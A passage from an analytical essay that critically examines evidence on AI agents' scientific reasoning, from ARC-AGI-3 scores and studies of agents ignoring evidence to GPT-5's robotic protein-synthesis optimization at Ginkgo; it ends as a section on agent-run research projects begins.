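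The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features any developer can call. TNW also corrects a comparison between Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and Sol's 7.8% without it, which had spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. The fair comparison between the two models is 62.7% to 7.8%.

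The best system to compare with people is therefore the model with a general-purpose memory but no programs or hints about the games. That system can keep track of an investigation, which counts against the claim that a language model can't. However, its memory only needs to last until the game ends, and its weights don't change.

Efficiency in actions is also different from efficiency in cost. Astra's best standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, and its best run with the adapter cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

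### Blind presses and exhaustive search

A player might also win without understanding the game. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, claims that all 25 public games can be beaten by strategies that need no intelligent exploration. Liew counts ten games that need a single blind action, five that need one particular action after some probing, and eight that need the same action repeated 50 to 200 times. Of the other two, one was beaten with more than thirty presses of one key and the other with a mixture of actions.

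There are good reasons to doubt this result, which, if right, would make a high score on the public games weak evidence of forming hypotheses. ARC Prize designed every game with at least six levels, so one press shouldn't complete a game. Liew also found that in 18 of the 25 games, a click without coordinates causes an error that the software reports as a win. Liew says that the main experiments didn't use this fault, but in ft09, which Liew's agent won with one click in every run, the software logged an error just before the win. Liew's random player also won none of the 25 games with 200 actions each, though it should probably have won some if ten of them could be won with one press.

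It is just as hard to believe that pressing one key 50 times completed any of the eight games in that group, since their human baselines range from 350 to 1,843 actions in total. ARC Prize had also checked that a million random actions never beat a level after the first, although random play differs from repeating one key.

Systematic search is a more serious challenge. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that learns nothing and contains no language model. It divides the screen into blocks of one colour, guesses which blocks are buttons, and keeps a map of every state it has reached and every action it has tried there. It then goes to the nearest action it hasn't tried. On the six games of a 2025 preview, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in eight-hour runs. In a shorter test on the three private games, with 4,000 actions per game, an agent built on GPT-4.1 that could write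 programs completed five levels, while a player pressing keys at random completed six.

So in the preview, completing levels was poor evidence of understanding. The preview ranked players by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Under the present scoring, the same search would score almost nothing. If people need 50 actions for a level and the search needs 4,000, it scores $(50/4000)^2$, or about 0.02%, for that level. The search wouldn't actually finish the level, because ARC Prize now stops an agent after five times the human median number of actions.

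Liew also entered a search program in the competition, and it scored 30% on hidden games, about the same as Claude Opus 5's official score. But the program tries out sequences of moves offline and then plays only the solution it has found, so its trial moves apparently don't count as actions, while those of a person or a language model do. Liew adds that the score covers only some of the hidden games.

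None of this explains Astra's results on the semi-private set. Astra used fewer actions than people do, whereas blind search uses many more. Liew's shortcuts come from the public games, and Liew accepts that the hidden games are the real test.

Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, which would leave the model less to discover during the test. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. In one run, Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles, though the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official list, but it can't inspect what companies train on. Hiding the games protects against memorized solutions better than against practice on similar games. People who play video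 games also have some of this practice.

In the hidden games, as in the public ones, the same action in the same state always has the same effect. This simplifies the games, because a player, unlike the agent that faced the unreliable machine, never has to repeat an action to confirm its effect.

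## What agents do with the evidence they collect

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that an agent can work out unfamiliar rules in few actions. They don't show how the agent treats evidence, for example whether it drops an idea when the evidence contradicts it. An agent that reaches the right answer while ignoring such evidence may have been lucky, and may fail on the next problem.

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. In four areas, the agent carries out a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating a microscope. In a fifth, it plans how to make a molecule from ingredients it can buy. In the other three, it has to work out the hidden layout of an electrical circuit, the ions in a solution or the structure of an unknown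 molecule. For the ion task, a simulated laboratory lets the agent add reagents, run flame tests and measure acidity, but the agent has only a limited amount of the sample.

The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each with two scaffolds. ReAct prompts the model to write out its thoughts, while the other scaffold only passes tool calls back and forth. Claude with ReAct identified the ions correctly in 60% of runs when there were three to five candidates, and in 28% when there were 15 or more. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 6% and 0%. The procedural tasks were often easier, and Claude successfully built a model of a molecule on a surface every time.

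### From a record to a graph

To study the reasoning itself, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of agent runs, twenty messages at a time. It marked where the agent stated a hypothesis, ran a test, received evidence, made a judgement or committed to an answer. In a second pass, it drew arrows between these steps, for example from a hypothesis to a test of it, from evidence to a judgement, or from a hypothesis to its revised version. Software then searched the graphs for patterns such as an untested claim, which appears as a hypothesis with no arrow to any test.

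In one of these runs, Claude had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It suspected an isopropyl ester and used a tool to predict that molecule's spectrum. The prediction contained a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal in nearly the same place came from only three. Claude wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

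In the graph, an arrow marks the agent's judgement as contradicting its hypothesis, and no arrow leads from the hypothesis to a revision. The contradiction label is fair because, although an inaccurate simulation might put a signal in the wrong place, an isopropyl group has six of these hydrogens regardless of the simulation.

In another run, Claude received a list of twenty molecules with the right chemical formula, including the molecule it was trying to identify. It wrote that it would focus on those with a certain chemical group, then tested a molecule with 16 carbon atoms, although the formula required 18. Ríos-García and colleagues count this as ignoring evidence, and again they seem to be right.

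### What the percentages count

The overall figures come from about 620 records, all made with ReAct, because the other scaffold doesn't ask for written reasoning. Agents left some evidence unused in 68% of them and made untested claims in 53%. They revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%. The models differed a good deal:

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
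|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

(The paper's appendix also gives revision rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o in its text, which are hard to square with the overall 26%.)

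A record counts towards the 68% if the agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains. Suppose an agent receives ten results in a run and has a 10.8% chance of overlooking each one. The chance that it overlooks at least one is

$$1 - (1-0.108)^{10} \approx 0.68$$

so the figure could describe an agent that uses about nine results in ten. An agent that makes more tool calls also has more chances to overlook something. This may be why Claude, the most successful of the three models, has the worst figure for unused evidence.

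Claude's labelling instructions also defined evidence very broadly. Every tool result counted, even the reply to a command that only copied a file. A researcher has no reason to comment on such a reply. This probably helps explain why agents "ignored" evidence in 82% of records from the procedural tasks but in only 60% of records from tasks with something hidden to find.

The 26% is the share of all records in which a contrary result led to a revision. Those records include runs where the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so the figure doesn't measure how often contrary results led to one. Of Claude's records, 41% contain such a revision and 23% contain an unresolved contradiction. One record can contain both, but the figures don't suggest that Claude usually ignores a contradiction once it has noticed one. Claude also usually changed its hypotheses when the rule changed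 in the machine game.

### Can the labels be trusted?

Three experts checked Claude's labels on 25 records. They agreed with the labels 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. But they seem to have reviewed Claude's labels rather than labelling the records from scratch. Reviewers notice wrong arrows more easily than missing ones, and missing arrows define both unused evidence and untested claims. Claude also had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure about, which would make agents look worse.

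The instructions also didn't allow an arrow from evidence straight to the next test, so if an agent read a result and chose a sensible next test without commenting on the result, the graph would show the result as unused. But a model can use a result without writing about it, because its written reasoning "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside it, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell puts it in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

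Better evidence comes from 773 records that experts, rather than a model, labelled using a different list of behaviours. In the ReAct runs, they found 255 places where Claude repeated tool calls without taking in new information, and only 77 where it recognized a dead end and changed course. For GPT-4o, the counts were 390 and 27. These counts support the basic complaint that the agents often failed to learn from their results.

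The position paper *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In eight of them, the agent used incorrect reasoning to reach a result that looked right, and the reasoning failed when conditions changed.

### The model's share and the scaffold's

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the faults lie in the models and that better scaffolds alone can't repair them. To estimate how much each contributes, they first gave every model multiple-choice questions on each area, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the probability $p$ that a run succeeds. In simplified form, it is

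$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + b_K\theta_K + b_R\theta_R + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \ldots$$

where $\theta_K$ and $\theta_R$ are the model's knowledge and reasoning ability in that area, and the remaining terms cover the task and its difficulty. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

A factor's share of the variance depends on how much the experimenters varied it. They compared three models of very different ability but only two simple scaffolds, both of which keep a plain running history. If they had compared three similar models and two very different scaffolds, the scaffold could have had the larger share. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra's score rose sharply when the scaffold handled memory differently.

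The formula also gives the scaffold the same effect on every model, which hides a large difference in the study's results. GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded at the surface-building task with ReAct and always succeeded with the other scaffold. On the task of training a program to predict the properties of materials, its success rate rose from 0% to 80%. Malformed replies affected 41% of this model's records, so formatting may have caused much of its trouble.

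*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold designed to make agents revise their beliefs. The agent keeps several competing causal models and picks experiments on which they disagree. It records each causal model's prediction before seeing the result. When a prediction fails, the agent revises the causal model that made it, rejecting any revision that contradicts earlier results. On a set of problems about unfamiliar physical laws, GPT-5.5 succeeded on its first try 7% of the time with an ordinary scaffold. With this one, it succeeded 56% of the time and ran fewer experiments. Four other scaffolds designed to improve agents got no higher than 11%.

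So a scaffold can fix much of this, at least with a newer model. Like the models that found "all" rules once they had to list their hypotheses first, GPT-5.5 had the ability but didn't routinely use it. Developers might be able to train models to do so, and Ríos-García and colleagues propose using their own tasks for this.

### Starting from someone else's progress

Ríos-García and colleagues also started agents partway through tasks that the agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They inserted part of an earlier run into the context at the start of a new one, using either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. Software repeated the tool calls from the inserted part so that the new run actually began from that point.

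Agents training a program to predict materials' properties succeeded more often when given just one or two steps from a successful run. Early steps made little difference to agents identifying ions or molecules, whose success rate rose sharply only when they were given nearly the whole run. Nearly complete failed runs lowered the success rate on these tasks to 12% or less.

According to the paper's summary, the faulty reasoning patterns persisted even when agents were given nearly complete successful runs to work from. But this experiment measured whether agents solved the task, and the runs helped a lot with that. It doesn't show whether agents still ignored evidence after receiving the runs.

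It is also unclear how much a scientist would gain from the early steps. The first two entries in a colleague's notebook might just list the reagents on the shelf, with most of the useful evidence coming later. But a nearly complete failed run may leave little of the sample for further tests. Agents probably followed the mistaken reasoning they inherited, as models did in the earlier experiments with mistakes in the context, but the same notes might mislead a person too.

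### How scientists treat contrary results

Ríos-García and colleagues write that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would". In Science News, one of them, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, contrasts AI with human scientists, who revisit their ideas and change their minds as needed. But the study didn't test human scientists on the same tasks or label records of their work in the same way, so the percentages can't show that agents differ from researchers.

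People share some of these faults. Wason's participants mostly proposed tests that fitted their guesses, and many adults in the machine game stopped testing before they had enough evidence. Most of these participants were ordinary adults working on short puzzles, so the results are only a rough guide to what trained scientists do in their own field.

The history of science shows that keeping a theory after a contrary result can be reasonable. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit and searched for a planet they called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and general relativity explained Mercury's motion in 1915. In 2011, when an experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, most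 physicists suspected a fault in the equipment, and the experimenters eventually found a loose cable.

Graphs of these episodes would contain contradictions that stayed unresolved for months or decades. But unlike the agent in the isopropyl run, the scientists tested their explanations for the contrary results by looking for the planet and checking the equipment. The agent blamed the simulation without checking it, though it could have simulated a similar molecule with only three of those hydrogens and compared the two.

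Scientists also get help from other people. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that peer review, replication and the risk to one's reputation hold scientists to standards that an agent working alone doesn't face. A scientist who overlooks a contrary result may hear about it from a colleague. A fair comparison would therefore be between an agent and a researcher who both work alone, or between an agent with reviewers and a research group.

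The simplest way to get a baseline would be to have chemistry students identify the same ions with the same tools while thinking aloud, and label their transcripts the same way. If the students used nearly all their results and revised their ideas whenever the evidence required it, the difference between them and the agents would be large. Even then, it might be a difference of degree, since Claude revised its hypotheses in about three times as many records as GPT-OSS-120B did.

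### Updating a belief when asked

To apply Bayes' rule to the unknown molecule, suppose the agent is 90% sure that it is the isopropyl ester ($H_1$). It gives the other 10% to a rival molecule with three hydrogens in that position ($H_2$). The measured signal $E$ comes from three hydrogens. If the agent thinks a faulty measurement would produce this 2% of the time under $H_1$, and that it would appear 95% of the time under $H_2$, then

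$$P(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.16$$

(All these numbers are invented.) One result should take the agent from 90% to 16% confidence in the ester.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models can make such updates. One of their tests, ProteinWorld, invents classes of protein, properties that each class tends to have, and experiments that measure those properties. Every player starts with the same probabilities for the classes. The model repeatedly chooses an experiment, reads the result and states its new probabilities. A program that applies Bayes' rule to the same results calculates what the probabilities should be. The error measure penalizes a model most for giving a very low probability to a hypothesis that the evidence still supports. Comparing the model with a second program, which chooses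 its own experiments, shows how much bad updating worsens the model's final result.

Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models calculated the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer in versions of the task with no exact formula. Filbry and colleagues suggest that current models may not need special scaffolds for updating beliefs.

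These results show that language models can weigh evidence correctly. But in ProteinWorld, the model is given the possible classes and their starting probabilities, and is prompted to update those probabilities after the evidence arrives. The agent with the unknown molecule had to think of the rival structure itself and judge how likely a faulty result was. If it had put that chance at 50% instead of 2%, Bayes' rule would have left it 83% sure of the ester. So an agent can follow the rule perfectly and still keep a bad hypothesis if it overestimates the chance that the evidence is faulty.

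Filbry and colleagues also used Twenty Questions, in which the model has to come up with its own questions and list of possible animals. This is closer to research, but they still asked the model for updated probabilities each round. Updating when asked doesn't show that an agent will stop to reconsider its beliefs in the middle of a long investigation.

### A register of hypotheses

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, studied what an agent does with its evidence without being asked. They had GPT-5.5 investigate which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atoms favors for a family of compounds, and explain the pattern. The agent might know some chemistry, but it had to run calculations to find out how this computer model behaves. They tested two versions of the agent, both using GPT-5.5 and the same calculation tools. One made a plan, carried it out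 and replanned, while the other had a register of its hypotheses. Each version ran three times.

Every hypothesis in the register has a probability, and only evidence that passes a check can change that probability. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported once its probability reaches 0.8, and as refuted once it falls to 0.2. The agent can also refine hypotheses, merge them, or set aside those it can't test further.

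The planning agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the register usually followed a hypothesis with a test, and new evidence with a changed probability. In a related task about a different family of compounds, it lowered the probability of a textbook explanation from 0.50 to 0.14 after testing, and raised that of another hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83.

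The zero partly reflects a difference between the two versions. Only one had a register for recording probabilities, and the planning agent could have changed its mind without writing down a number. GPT-5.5 might also have updated its beliefs in private reasoning that the log didn't capture. Still, a recent reasoning model without a register left no explicit record of revising its beliefs in any of its three runs, which suggests that models don't automatically make a habit of using the skill Filbry and colleagues measured.

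A register makes updates visible, but the agent still decides how much each piece of evidence matters. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's three tasks, every hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. They acknowledge that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested them hard enough. One way to find out would be to start the agent with a plausible but false hypothesis at 0.9 and see whether it runs the test that would refute it.

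## Language models that direct laboratory experiments

The agent with the register of hypotheses ran its tests on a computer model of atoms, so it never had to deal with clumping powder or a pump that dispensed too little liquid. Companies and universities have also connected language models to laboratory robots, which can measure things that nobody has written down. The results of these robotic experiments depend on the equipment and materials as well as on the model's reasoning.

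In one of the largest projects of this kind, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, used GPT-5 for six months to find a cheaper way of making a protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

Biologists usually make proteins inside living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break bacteria open and mix the contents, called lysate, with DNA that encodes the protein and with chemicals that supply energy and building blocks. GPT-5 had to find the mixture with the lowest cost per gram of protein. The test protein glows green, so a mixture's brightness shows how much protein it has made. The search is hard because there are many ingredients and the best amount of one can depend on the amounts of the others.

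### One round, from design to result

The project had six rounds, numbered from 0. In round 0, GPT-5 designed mixtures from what its weights contained, without seeing any example recipes or results. Round 1 was the first to use experimental data:

1. GPT-5 received the protein yields of the 7,502 mixtures from round 0.
2. It wrote notes on what the results suggested and designed new plates. A plate has 384 small wells. Each design tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, and the other wells held controls and samples of known concentration.
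3. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design, for instance that the ingredients were in stock and the volumes allowed. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed, because some failed this check. A second language model, prompted to act as the head of a laboratory, scored the rest.
4. Robots filled each well with 2 microlitres of a standard buffer, up to 11 of the ingredients GPT-5 had chosen, 2 of DNA and 5 of lysate. They usually kept the plates at 30°C for 20 hours and then measured the green light.
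5. Software compared the brightness with that of the known samples, worked out the yields and returned them to GPT-5.

Round 1 produced cheaper mixtures with about the same yields as before. GPT-5's notes also repeatedly included requests for ingredients that weren't on its list. The team had the model rank these requests, bought the ingredients that were for sale and made them available in rounds 2 and 3.

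| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Yields from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the ingredients GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and lysate, internet access, a computer, a rival laboratory's recipe, more detailed data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Scoring of designs by criteria that human experts wrote |

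(The mixtures in the table add up to 28,008, although Smith and colleagues give the total as 29,527. The often-quoted figure of 36,000 covers the whole project, including plates outside these rounds.)

The software check mattered a good deal. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws, but that count leaves out the designs the check had already rejected, so it reflects the performance of GPT-5 and the checking software together. The scores from the second language model were less useful. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in rounds 3 and 4, when the team didn't score the designs.

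### Where the 40% came from

The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the benchmark, a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University that cost $698 per gram. The new mixture's yield was also 27% higher. The team took the benchmark's figures from Jewett's publication and didn't run the recipe themselves.

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes:

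$$\frac{\$1676}{2.4} \approx \$698 \qquad\qquad \frac{\$1283}{3.04} \approx \$422$$

The first fraction is for the benchmark and the second is for the new mixture, whose cost per litre follows from the other two numbers. The new mixture therefore costs about $393 less per litre. Based on the published chemical costs of $60 and $26 per gram, GPT-5's choice of chemicals accounts for only about $65 of this saving. The other $328 or so comes from using less lysate and DNA. The benchmark recipe is 30% lysate, whereas Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed the share at 25% and used about 40% less DNA.

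GPT-5's mixtures may still account for part of that saving, since they kept the yield high with less of the expensive ingredients. But Ginkgo's staff had also improved the DNA and lysate after round 2, which could have raised the yield of any recipe. Running Jewett's recipe with the same amounts of Ginkgo's lysate and DNA would have separated these effects.

Costs fell and yields rose sharply in round 3, but so many things changed at once that nobody can say which was responsible. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that Jewett described the resulting recipe as "broadly similar" to his own and said it was hard to know how much his published work had helped.

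GPT-5 did propose one of the main ideas before it saw Jewett's paper. The mixtures need the building blocks of RNA, and GPT-5 noted that the usual form was one of the largest costs. It suggested cheaper precursors, which were also central to Jewett's savings. It could have learned about these precursors from older papers in its training data, but a chemist would draw on the same papers.

People did much of the remaining work. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that people had chosen the problem, the objective and the limits on the experiments, while GPT-5 handled the details of the design. Staff also wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the lysate and DNA, and loaded the machines. They repeated the most promising reactions by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those repeats.

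### Optimizing, following a procedure and explaining

Optimizing, following a fixed procedure, and testing an explanation can look alike when a robot carries them out. In optimization, the experimenter tries to raise or lower a measured quantity and doesn't need to know why a change helps. In a fixed procedure, she already knows the steps and has to carry them out properly. To test an explanation, she works out what should happen if it is true and if it is false, then checks.

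GPT-5 was mainly optimizing, which conventional software can also do. One common method, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of each untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tests settings with good predicted outcomes, or with predictions uncertain enough that the outcomes could be good. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an earlier laboratory that used this method, without a language model, to control the composition of thin films. The University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* describes a system that grows silver films under the control of a machine-learning algorithm. The system needed an average of 2.3 attempts to produce a film with the requested optical properties.

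Smith and colleagues don't report a comparison between GPT-5 and an optimizer of this sort. Given the same ingredients and number of plates, an optimizer might have found mixtures just as cheap. GPT-5 also used many experiments, testing about 24 times as many mixtures as the 1,231 in Jewett's study. But an ordinary optimizer only adjusts the settings it has, so it couldn't have requested new ingredients, flagged unreliable measurements or used a rival's paper.

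GPT-5 also offered explanations. In round 5, mixtures containing the compound spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for mixtures without it. GPT-5 suggested that spermidine stabilizes DNA and RNA and helps the cell's protein-making machinery. But three of the six best mixtures contained no spermidine, and GPT-5, which chose where to add it, may have added it mostly to mixtures that were better for other reasons.

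Adding spermidine to half the wells containing the same mixture would show whether it raises the yield. Testing the explanation would require another experiment, such as measuring whether the RNA lasts longer with spermidine. Smith and colleagues found GPT-5's explanations plausible but said that further experiments are needed to test them.

An explanation would also help researchers predict where a mixture will fail. When the team used one of its best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six of them, and another test detected nine. Researchers can't work out what to change for the rest just from knowing the best mixture for the green protein.

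### Four other laboratory agents

The agent in *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026) mostly follows a procedure. It measures how electricity flows through devices made from sheets of material one or two layers thick, and it can run a series of experiments for days. Experts help write its instructions as a decision tree. Each step has one narrow question and a number that the measurement has to reach.

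An ordinary program could do much of such a procedure. A language model may still be useful for writing the tree, or for handling a result that doesn't fit it. People still have to help prepare new instructions for every new type of device. The agent doesn't yet propose questions or design experiments to decide between explanations, which its developers leave for future work.

Takahara and Mizoguchi, who designed the register of hypotheses, also worked on an agent that grows thin films of a battery material. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had the agent keep a written account of how the process works and revise it as results came in. Over 18 experiments, the agent grew highly crystalline films and found that crystallization begins abruptly at a threshold temperature and works best between 650 and 690°C.

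A conventional optimizer could probably have found that temperature range, because the agent was varying a setting and measuring the film's quality. The optimizer would normally have returned the best settings, and people would have had to interpret the pattern. The agent's account also predicts that films grown well outside the range will be poor. It describes how quality depends on temperature, but it may not explain why the threshold exists.

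A system that studies brewer's yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden is closer to testing explanations. Researchers gave it the yeast's genome, information about its metabolism and the results of earlier studies (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). The system chooses questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its understanding. An optimizer couldn't replace it because there is no single quantity to maximize.

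However, the Chalmers system combines language models with automated reasoning, software that derives conclusions from stated facts by formal rules. Wik doesn't separate their contributions. Ross King, who leads the research, built a robot scientist called Adam that tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, long before today's language models. So software can test explanations without a language model, at least in a field where people have already written the relevant knowledge in a formal language.

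A failed experiment with Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows how much the choice of tests matters. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article, Google and Molecule.one combined Gemini with a chemistry system called Maria. Within three days, the system proposed a new reaction that would remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks. It then planned 384 experiments, each with a pair of starting compounds, and chemists adjusted the plan.

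The nitrogen atom didn't come out as expected. Chemists eventually found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the system had noticed beforehand. One experiment the system had proposed without the problem ingredient did work.

Suppose the chemists had considered two explanations, that the proposed reaction never works or that the two ingredients spoil it. Both predict failure whenever the two ingredients are present, so even hundreds of such failures wouldn't help show which explanation is right. A single test without the pair could settle the question. Varying the starting compounds 384 times couldn't reveal whether the two ingredients were at fault, because nearly all the tests included them.

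After the chemists and the system replaced the ingredient and changed some other conditions, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the final round, all the steps took place in one container, and six of seven reactions worked. Gemini and Maria proposed a good idea that an optimizer couldn't have found by adjusting settings, but chemists worked out why the first attempt failed.

### What goes wrong in a real laboratory

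Programmers have written every rule that affects a simulation's result, but a laboratory result may depend on something nobody thought to record, and laboratory equipment sometimes breaks.

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports on a visit to the A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials through the night and an AI agent proposes what to try next. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots can't always recover. When they can't, an alert wakes a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. Early on, the staff had to rig a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

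Hidden conditions can be worse than broken equipment because the results still look normal. For example, traces of gas in the vacuum chamber can change how a silver film grows. The University of Chicago system handles this by first growing a very thin test layer, which gives its algorithm information about the conditions in that run.

The Ginkgo experiments also had hidden conditions. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20, so a mixture might look better only because it had incubated longer. From round 3 on, GPT-5 received the actual incubation times, the ingredients' batch numbers and any errors the machines had logged.

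Even the container made a large difference. The table gives yields in grams per litre for some of the best mixtures, numbered here for convenience.

| Mixture | 384-well plate | 96-well plate | 2-millilitre tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, from publication | about 0.25 | not available | 2.39 |
| 1, the cheapest | 0.29 | 0.66 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.52 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 2.77 |

Mixture 1 yielded about ten times as much in a tube as in the plates that GPT-5 mostly used. Smith and colleagues think this is probably because oxygen reaches the mixture more easily in a tube. Mixture 3 had the highest plate yield in the table, but in a tube it yielded less than mixture 1, which had the lowest plate yield of the three. The plate yields of mixtures 2 and 3 also varied widely between identical wells. A simulation would have shown the differences between tube and plate only if its programmers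 had already known to include the effect of the container.

Laboratory results are also slow and noisy. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a program can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and check each one at almost no cost. In biology, each test takes time and money and gives only part of an answer.

In some early plates at Ginkgo, the spread between wells with the same mixture was more than 40% of the average yield. Averaging $n$ wells divides the spread by $\sqrt{n}$, so with four wells the average was still uncertain by about

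$$\frac{40\%}{\sqrt{4}} = 20\%$$

and GPT-5 couldn't reliably have recognized an ingredient that raised the yield by 10%. It pointed out the problem in its notes. Ginkgo's staff then tested the solutions by hand, diluted some so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids forming in them. The typical spread fell to 17%, which reduces the uncertainty of a four-well average to about 8.5%.

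### Skills that nobody wrote down

GPT-5 detected from the numbers that something was wrong, but people handling the liquids had to fix it. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes another case. After receiving new ingredients, GPT-5 put so many of them into a design that the amount of water came out negative. The technicians noticed and ran the experiment anyway, with slightly more liquid in each well than planned.

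OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work still involves practical details that need experienced operators. One view is that this is an engineering gap, and that with enough sensors and better robots, an agent could do the rest. Some of the fixes above gave the system information it had lacked, such as the test layer and the record of incubation times. Others, such as the diluted solutions and the fake finger, adapted the materials or the equipment to the robots. The decision trees for the quantum devices put some of the experts' skill into writing.

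On a stronger view, this practical work is part of experimenting. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. He found that none succeeded from published instructions alone, and that the successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built one. Somebody also has to decide whether the apparatus worked before a measurement can count as evidence. A system that receives only a file of yields leaves that decision to others, so at most it plans and analyzes an experiment that other people perform.

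The stronger view is right about how much judgement goes into a result. For example, a 2023 paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials from the A-Lab. Outside researchers doubted that the materials were new and that the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. But the view doesn't easily fit the way human researchers divide their work. Few people would say that the head of a large laboratory has stopped doing research just because she hasn't handled a pipette for years and relies on students and technicians to tell her when a solution has gone cloudy.

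She did learn at the bench, though, and can go back to it when a result makes no sense. GPT-5 could not look at a cloudy solution or order a trial run of the dispensing machine. Those are limits of the system OpenAI and Ginkgo built, and its engineers could have added a camera and control of the machine. Collins's laser study doesn't show that these additions would fail, since those who acquired the skill did so by watching others, trying things and seeing what happened.

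## Research projects carried out by agents and judged by researchers

In the Ginkgo laboratory, people chose one number for GPT-5 to lower, the cost per gram. Many research projects have no such number, so somebody has to decide what would count as a good answer. These projects also require choosing a question worth asking and doing the work. An agent might do one of these jobs well and another badly.

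In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

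### The two questions

The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona (its stable patterns of behaviour) into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights. The agent had to produce a method, find out whether the traits could vary independently, and test whether they affected a behaviour it hadn't trained.

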